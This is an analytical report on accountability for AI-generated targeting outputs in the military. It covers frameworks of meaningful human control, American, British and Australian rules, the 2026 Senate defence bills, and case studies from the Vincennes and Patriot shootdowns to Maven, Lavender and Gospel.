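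Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the crew, and the aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so formally only the pilots could have failed.

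Elish acknowledges that both sets of operators made serious mistakes. Her cases and the press coverage of them show how blame can fall on the nearest human, but not how often it does. In her counterexample, the press blamed the computer after the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients. That coverage came nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software error. A strike on civilians may draw public attention within hours, long before anyone has examined the model, so the situation of the analyst and the commander is closer to that of the Air France pilots than to that of the Therac-25 technicians.

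### Accepting responsibility in advance, and tracing it back

One answer to the gap is for someone to accept responsibility before any harm occurs. In 2015, Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person of high standing accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon later does, which they called "blank check responsibility". Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects armed forces to write rules for AI accidents much as they have for ships that run aground. She also shows that people are already responsible for machines they don't directly control. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does the job more safely, but they remain responsible for the aircraft.

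Sparrow objects that this punishes officers for things they could not control. Accepting a role creates duties to explain, report and put things right, but it does not make someone blameworthy for an error that no care on their part could have prevented. A ship's captain can fairly answer for a grounding that happened while the captain slept, because the captain wrote the standing orders and could remove an unfit watch officer. A commander who can neither change the software's settings nor take it out of use has accepted much the same burden with less power to prevent errors.

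A second answer is that someone may be responsible because of earlier negligence. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling a machine without proper warnings, and Sparrow accepts that a design team may be to blame for careless work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off whether the cockpit systems will allow a necessary override. A pilot who neglects the check and later cannot intervene is responsible because of that neglect, while a pilot who reasonably relied on the inspectors may not be.

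This reasoning covers most of the lorry case, but only if somebody kept a record of who knew about the tanker figure. It would not cover the version in which everybody took care.

### Tracking and tracing, applied to one recommendation

Meaningful human control is the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two necessary conditions for it.

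- **Tracking:** the decision-making system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or hardware lie between the humans and the effects.
- **Tracing:** it must always be possible to trace the outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and what its use may cause, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

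The "system" here includes the people and the interface. Tracking requires the system's output to depend on the facts, so that it would label the object a launcher if it were one but not if it were a water lorry. A model can give correct answers and still fail this test. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking also requires the output to respond to human reasons. If the commander had ruled out strikes near a water point, the recommendation should have changed.

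The system labels one tanker in twelve as a launcher, and each time it fails the factual part of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability, and the system might have met it with the check against a second source. If the check caught nine errors out of ten, the failure rate for tankers would fall to one in 120. By skipping the check, the analyst removed the part of the system that made it responsive.

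The tracing condition fails for a different reason. The supplier's engineers understood the tanker error but may not have known how the cell used the labels, and the commander knew how the cell used them but not about the error. If the annex had reached the headquarters, the commander would have known both. The tracing condition would then have been met even if the check had been skipped. The same two people would have died, but it would have been clearer who was to blame.

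The tracking and tracing conditions are only a minimum, even together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad goals. Zeiser adds that the tracking condition leaves unclear whether a system should follow its users' actual reasons or the morally right ones. Tracing is also weak because the "at least one human" it requires could be the analyst alone. This would satisfy the condition and still produce the crumple zone that Elish describes.

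### From meaningful human control to meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. They take control to mean that a human directly oversees a system and can intervene, and they argue that this wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the method. They place accountability in the whole unit's controls and norms, and try to shape the machine's choices rather than predict them.

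Their example is a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour based on the commander's intent. The commander approves the detour after it has begun.

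The proposal helps somewhat in assigning responsibility, because somebody has signed the limits in advance as a pre-authorisation, and Hepworth and colleagues want the machine's decisions to remain open to verification. The objection is that a commander who specifies only intent knows less about each strike. Approving a detour late does no harm, but approving a strike is useless once the missile has hit a lorry. A commander who orders a system to destroy launchers in a sector may know how often it errs under such orders and still know nothing about a particular vehicle it targets.

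Commanders have always delegated, but a human subordinate who receives an order also takes on responsibility for carrying it out carefully, and software cannot. Hepworth and colleagues reply to worries about a responsibility gap that a chain of human decisions always precedes deployment. That is correct, but such a chain also produces the problem of many hands, and holding the unit accountable does not settle which member should have noticed the lorry. Their case rests on an invented mission that goes well, so it offers no evidence of how often intent alone would prevent a wrongful strike.

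### Four tests of a fair assignment

Hepworth and colleagues report that definitions of meaningful control commonly require training, clear information, a means of intervening and enough time to use it. The operators Elish describes lacked some of these. The four requirements could serve as tests that any assignment of responsibility for an AI output should pass.

| Test | What the person needs | The analyst | The commander |
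|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to reject or change the output, or stop its use | Could correct the label | Could refuse the strike and slow the cell |
| Information | The evidence behind the output and the system's known errors | Had a second source, but not the tanker figure | Knew of two false labels, but not the tanker figure |
| Time | Long enough to use that evidence | Had 90 seconds for a check that may take four minutes | Had enough, unless a higher headquarters fixed the pace |
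| Competence | Training and practice in judging such outputs | Depends on training in comparing sources | Depends on training in how classifiers fail |

Assigning someone responsibility for a task is fair only if that person passes all four tests for it. It is unfair, for example, if the analyst has the evidence, the commander has the authority and neither has the time. When someone fails a test, responsibility shifts towards whoever could have supplied what was missing, such as the person who set the analyst's pace. But commanders who avoid asking for error rates cannot use their lack of information as an excuse, just as the drunk driver cannot use being drunk.

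Competence is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the procedure. The Air France pilots had the authority to fly the aircraft and, for the first minute or so, enough height to recover it, but they had little practice in flying by hand after the automation disconnected. An analyst who has seen only correct labels is similarly unprepared for the first wrong one.

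## Military rules and draft laws on who answers for AI outputs

An armed force that wants the right person to answer for an AI output has to name that person in advance. Most published rules on military AI assign duties to the senior officials who approve a system and to the commanders and operators who use a weapon. Hardly any name a post whose holder must answer for a wrong label or a misleading summary that reaches a commander through an intelligence database.

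### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Developers must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

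The 2023 version also requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Breaking Defense, a defence news outlet, described the revision as longer and clearer, with a flowchart of approvals and a new working group but no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The review identifies who approved a design, so an investigator can ask those three officials why. But it happens before the weapon is in use, and semi-autonomous weapons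 do not need it.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the word "appropriate" still has no clear definition. Suppose two units have the same weapon, and one gives its operator ten minutes and a video while the other gives twenty seconds and a label. Both can claim to apply an appropriate level of judgement. The term is vague for a reason. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a staff planning to destroy a bridge may have days, so a single minimum would endanger the crew or be trivial for the staff. The Pentagon could set different minimums for different situations, but the directive sets none.

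The directive's larger omission is decision-support software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that find, track and prioritise potential targets for an operator, so it covers the software inside a missile battery. Software that does the same work on a headquarters server, for people who will choose a weapon later, is not part of a weapon system in the ordinary sense. In the lorry case, the directive would govern how the commander and the weapon's crew used the missile, but it would not require anyone to test the classifier that produced the label or to tell the commander that it confused tankers with launchers.

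CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Maven would then need the same scrutiny as a missile. But a kill chain has no obvious boundary. Maven combines many data sources, and its models change far more often than a missile's hardware, so reviewers would have to decide which sources belong to the "weapon" and which updates require a new review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, but agrees that people cannot settle what "autonomous weapons" means while the Pentagon puts AI into more of them.

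The directive is under revision. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update it by September 3 and review it every year after that. He also ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. All the duties described above come from the 2023 version, and the Pentagon can change any of them without a vote in Congress.

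### Named officers in Britain, principles in Australia

The British rule, Joint Service Publication 936, is broader because it covers AI across defence, including intelligence tools as well as weapons. Defence organisations must appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee how their organisation applies the rules. The standard for people who use the systems is "appropriate human oversight", which is no more precise than the American phrase.

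Naming an officer gives an investigator someone to question first, even when the software was not connected to a weapon. In the lorry case, an investigator could fairly ask a Responsible AI Senior Officer why the annex with the tanker figure never reached the headquarters. Asking that officer why an analyst skipped a check would be much less fair, because someone who oversees AI for a whole organisation does not see the work of a cell clearing forty labels an hour. The British rule therefore helps most with faults in how an organisation buys and introduces software. Responsibility for the strike itself still depends on ordinary orders and the chain of command.

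Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires uses of AI to be lawful, follow a set of values-based principles, and have controls proportionate to the risk. Lawfulness includes legal review of new weapons under Article 36. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, accepts these principles but argues that they are not an operational standard because they do not state what a commander must do when an AI recommendation appears.

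The essay illustrates the problem with a strike decision at 02:47. A model supplied by a coalition partner recommends the strike with a confidence score of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff, whom the Australian commander has never met, spent sixteen hours building the target's pattern of life. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, improvises a check by radio and approves. The strike goes well, but the commander is still thinking about it six months later.

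One scene cannot show how often this happens, and the argument concerns published doctrine, so classified orders may be more specific. But the question about standards matters for any coalition. According to the essay, Australian commanders answer to Australian law but in practice work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. If the tool's designers assumed that a second analyst would check each target, and the Australian headquarters has no such analyst, each army may believe the other did the check.

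To fill the gap, the essay proposes a matrix that combines five targeting phases, three tempos (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive) and three roles for AI, from decision support to a recommendation that the system also executes. That makes 45 combinations, each with its own procedure. It would also consider a new legal review whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model. Several draft procedures name a post:

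- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising anything.
- A second authority approves strikes above a set threshold, such as a high estimate of civilian harm.
- The legal officer asks five questions, the first of which is whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not depend on the AI.

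These are more useful than another principle because an investigator could check whether each person followed the procedure. They also take time. The legal officer has thirty seconds, which leaves six seconds for each of the five questions, so the script could work only if the staff had prepared most of the answers earlier or the commander were free to let the opportunity pass.

### International texts

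The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, explicitly includes decision-support systems in its definition of military AI. States that endorse it commit to having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and to training the people who use or approve a system well enough to understand its limits and reduce automation bias. The declaration therefore covers all four phases of the command loop, but it is not legally binding and lets each state decide which official oversees which use.

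NATO's 2021 principles similarly state that "clear human responsibility shall apply" but do not specify who is responsible. The REAIM summits, intergovernmental meetings on responsible military AI, have produced further non-binding texts. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, about a third of the countries attending endorsed principles that included human responsibility and clear chains of command, but the United States and China did not.

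At the United Nations, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. The Cove notes that Australia was not among them and has instead sponsored working papers with the United States and Britain. A treaty built on that phrase would go further than the declarations because it would bind the states that joined. But the talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, so a treaty might not cover a system that nominates a target for a human to approve, however little the human knows about the target.

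### The Senate's proposals for the 2027 defence bill

In the United States, Congress could make some of these duties law through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year. Several senators introduced bills for this purpose in June 2026. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The AI provisions in the committee's version largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and include much of another by Mark Kelly, also a Democrat. The committee's Republican majority accepted these provisions into the base text.

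Under the committee's text, personnel would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon would have to design and use the systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association says the text also contains more specific requirements. Systems would need a way for humans to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses, and could not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

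Kelly's own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines ultimate human responsibility as the *ability* of a commander or operator to understand the context in which a weapon operates, to supervise, intervene in or end its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. A fair assignment of responsibility requires authority, information, competence and time, and this definition comes close to covering all but time. The bill requires the secretary of defense to provide that ability. For weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation must certify before fielding that the weapons allow commanders or operators that ability.

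Several provisions of Kelly's bill would have made a difference in the lorry case. Records of "human operator actions" would show that the analyst accepted the label without opening the second source. The previous week's two false launcher labels would arguably have gone into the incident repository, because the bill requires reports when a system selects targets contrary to the commander's intent, even if no attack follows. Operators could also report doubts about a system's reliability or interface "without fear of reprisal", but this might not cover an analyst's complaint about a superior's quota of forty labels an hour.

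The bill's qualifications weaken it. The design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duties to allow supervision and intervention apply only when they are "appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a missile with no radio link and argue that its design makes intervention inappropriate. The bill also covers any "artificial intelligence capability", which should include the decision-support system Maven, but its requirements on supervision, intervention and information refer to a weapon system. The record-keeping requirement is worded more broadly and would be easier to apply to decision support.

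The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, the Coons-Reed bill, is more specific about who approves a system. The under secretary for research and engineering must verify the system before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One official is easier to hold to account than three, but this official's main job is to develop new technology. The first verification must establish that "commanders, operators, and analysts" can exercise appropriate judgement, one of the few mentions of analysts in any of these texts. A verification lasts three years and also covers any "substantially similar variant", which leaves open whether a classifier that started mislabelling tankers after retraining would need a new one.

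It is unclear whether the Coons-Reed bill would cover Maven. The bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Maven fits this description. The opposite reading is somewhat stronger. The list of exceptions opens by describing them as categories of autonomous *weapon* systems, and the bill's separate risk levels for AI capabilities would be largely pointless if most capabilities that are not weapons were exempt. Even if the bill does cover Maven, those risk levels fit targeting badly. An AI capability reaches the higher level if it uses certain protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect its mission. Danger to civilians raises the level of a weapon, but the definition for AI capabilities does not mention it.

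Of the American proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), comes closest to addressing who answers for a targeting recommendation. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". Under the heading "accountable individuals", it would give the secretary 90 days to issue rules on the chain of command for each system. The bill would cover targeting software only if someone classed it as part of a weapon system.

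The committee's wording was not yet law in early December 2026. A failed House vote on the terms of debate became final on July 13, but the full House had passed its own bill by mid-October, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. That bill separately required an update to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The House Armed Services Committee released a final version on December 8, as Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. Both chambers still had to pass that version, which may have altered or dropped the provisions the Senate committee approved in June.

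### For and against a statutory minimum

The best argument for a statute is that the Pentagon can rewrite a directive. The June memorandum made this a practical concern, and O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would in effect override the memorandum by keeping humans in the kill chain. They also quote Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, who attributes the measure to a fear that autonomous systems could kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain", and so leave the United States exposed legally and ethically. A statute would address that fear only if it made the decision-maker identifiable. Repeating the word "appropriate" in an act of Congress would make the wording harder to repeal without making it clearer.

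Opponents can argue that every certification takes time, during which an enemy may field its own systems. The operational test office, which the bill would put in charge of testing, may also lack the capacity to certify systems, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. An understaffed office could issue late or superficial certificates, and a superficial one might be worse than none if commanders took it as a reason to stop asking about error rates.

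Another objection to legislation is that the technology changes faster than the law. This is less of a problem in defence than elsewhere because Congress passes a defence bill every year and could correct a definition in the next one. The objection also applies mainly to rules that depend on defining autonomy. A duty to record what the system recommended, what evidence the operator opened and what the operator did would suit a missile, a classifier or an agentic system, and would add little or no delay to a strike. The case for legislation is strongest for records and incident reports, and weakest for general wording about judgement.

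Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in how the Senate's measures protect civilians. Kelly's bill would set up an office to oversee how the Pentagon prevents and responds to civilian harm, and the office's duties would extend to targeting. The families of the two people in the lorry would then have an institution responsible for coordinating the investigation, but no right to compensation.

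### Limits set by a supplier

A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk 2–1 on September 25, 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September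 ruling still stood in mid-November.

The ruling makes contracts an unreliable way to restrict use, since a supplier that insists on limits may lose the customer and be treated as a threat. Even if Anthropic had won its terms, they would have had little effect on AI used for decision support. A ban on autonomous weapons does not apply when a human approves each strike, and it does not assign anyone to check the AI's recommendation. Contracts are better suited to requiring disclosure, such as sending a model's error rates to every headquarters that uses it.

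### The documents compared by phase

The table shows where each text would place a duty. "General" means the text covers AI at that phase but does not name a post responsible for a particular output.

| Document | Sensing | Orientation | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only within a weapon system | Only within a weapon system | Commander who authorises the weapon's use | Operator |
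| JSP 936 | General, under a Responsible AI Senior Officer | Same | Same | Same |
| Australian policy (2026) | General | General | General | General, with legal review of new weapons |
| Political Declaration (2023) | General | General | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses; training for those who approve them | Training for users; means to switch systems off |
| Kelly's bill | Records of target selection | Records of the system's logic | Commander must be able to understand and supervise the weapon | Commander or operator must be able to intervene |
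| Coons-Reed bill | Analysts' judgement, if the software is covered | Same | Commanders' judgement | Operators must be able to disengage the system |
| *HALO Act* | If the weapon system's AI generates targets | If it prioritises targets | If it recommends targets or courses of action | If it engages targets |

Sensing and orientation have the fewest posts named as responsible, even though the mistake about the lorry began there. The gap may be smaller in practice, because standing orders and job descriptions assign many duties that national policy leaves out. It may also be larger, because duties assigned on paper are not always performed. In the lorry case, for example, the analyst skipped a check that orders required.

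## What investigations and reporting show about incidents before 2026

How people perform the duties that rules assign them usually becomes public only after an attack has gone wrong. Investigators have closely studied two sets of mistaken attacks that involved automated command systems. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Both systems followed rules that engineers had written, so the cases show little about how a machine-learning classifier fails, but more about what people do with a machine's output when they have a few minutes or less. The evidence on machine learning, from Syria, Somalia and Gaza, is more recent but much thinner, because it rests largely on journalists and their sources.

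### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

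The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. It transmitted a Mode III identification code, which both civil and military aircraft use, and never the military Mode II code.

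Later accounts disagree about what the displays showed, partly because the ship had several kinds:

- Each console had a small read-out that gave the altitude as a number, along with any codes Aegis had matched to the aircraft.
- The large screens in front of the captain showed position, course and speed, but could not show altitude in real time.
- A separate indicator showed identification replies that Aegis had not necessarily matched to any aircraft.

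The fact-checking site Snopes states that no console showed a Mode II code, which matches the tapes, but the identification supervisor did see one on a separate indicator and announced an F-14. According to Fogarty, the supervisor had selected the airliner at take-off and then left the indicator set to receive signals from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. It could therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day. Another operator then labeled the airliner "F-14" on the large screen, which now showed the supervisor's mistaken identification beside accurate radar data.

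The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last minute, the tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, eventually yelling, although the coordinator's own read-out would have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation.

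*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a third possibility. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and may then have given the old number to an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier. In that case, anyone who called up 4474 would have received the wrong aircraft's data. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks only in the sense that no second aircraft shared the number 4131. His timeline records an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds and getting an aircraft 110 nautical miles away at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been flying at about 380. The near match is consistent with the third explanation but does not prove it.

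The officer whom the captain, Will Rogers, relied on for air defence passed him the reports of a descent. The console in front of that officer showed the altitude, but the officer testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Another officer stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft, and spent much of that time on the gunboats. The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

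The sensor data were correct. The error occurred during orientation, when the crew worked out what the aircraft was and what it was doing. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the reported altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and kept approaching would have looked dangerous at any altitude.

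The finding that Aegis worked as designed leaves open whether the design was good. Ding writes that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators in combat had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalled that the Navy gave its comments on the written specification in a single meeting of a few hours. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking at a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

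Nobody was punished. Crist issued a non-punitive letter of censure to the air-defence officer for not checking the information, but Crowe objected and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered its withdrawal. Carlucci announced psychological testing of operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A court dismissed a lawsuit against the government and the system's makers. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

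### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq. On the night of March 22, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery fired and killed the Tornado's two crew members.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification transponder was not replying, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode. Its communications equipment was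 still on the way from the United States, so the battery could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had the authority to hold fire, but did not have enough of the information, time or competence that a fair assignment of responsibility also requires. The error occurred in sensing, where the system mislabelled a real object because of criteria that somebody had programmed before the war.

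*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for over 35 years, describes how the second shootdown followed an attempt to add a human check. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look first. On April 2, a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, that order removed the last obstacle to firing. The Patriot missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

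Central Command's summary gives a different account of whether anyone meant to fire. As reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. Each report made operators at the other sites "increasingly confident", although the reports were not really independent because all three came from the same kind of equipment. If Hawley is right instead, the director had the power to stop the attack but did not know, or forgot, what the order would do in that mode.

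A Pentagon advisory committee, the Defense Science Board (2005), described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had wrongly classified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. Crews trained to trust every warning were badly prepared for false alarms at that rate.

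The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also said that the encrypted identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley had warned the Army about overreliance on the automatic mode in 1992. This is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by tracing responsibility back to earlier choices, and most of the people who made those choices were far from the batteries.

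None of them was publicly held responsible for the deaths. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted in the F/A-18 case. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which he considered unfair. Both statements can be true if the Army did not act on the recommendation.

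### Barisha and the strikes in Somalia

On the night of October 26, 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, who lost his right arm in the attack, told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

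The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated the strike, but never released the results, and no one has publicly answered for the deaths.

According to the public account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but a vehicle's presence near a raid does not show who is in it. If Barakat is right, the error occurred in orientation, when somebody concluded that the vehicle was a threat. The reporting does not establish whether the software called it hostile, or what else the commander saw before deciding. It does suggest that accurate detection can add risk. Without it, the three men might have driven past unnoticed, and it gives the commander more objects to judge in the same few minutes.

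The US military also brought Maven to Somalia in December 2017, to an airbase where US special forces were stationed. Its models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, and found no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, could suggest the stronger conclusion that AI caused the rise (Shabibi, 2026).

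The comparison is evidence against the claim that AI had already made American strikes safer for civilians, but it cannot show that AI made them more dangerous. The number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified, so nobody outside the military can compare them with the others. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and looser rules could raise both the number of strikes and the number of civilians killed in each.

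### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The dispute over AI in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023 is mainly about how Israeli staff checked AI recommendations, and less about any single strike. The Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, another system, reportedly scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Both belong to the orientation stage, because their outputs concern what a building is for or who a person is.

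In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the AI system Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, and the officers said checks often did little more than confirm that the target was a man. They also said the military had approved wide use of the list after a sample suggested that about 90% of the names were correct.

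If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would reveal that the system had wrongly picked a woman, but not that it had picked a man who had inherited a militant's phone or shared his name. According to the officers, a human approved each target without the information needed to find most of the errors.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says such tools help analysts in the early stages of intelligence work, and that analysts must then examine each target independently to verify that it meets the requirements of international law and military directives.

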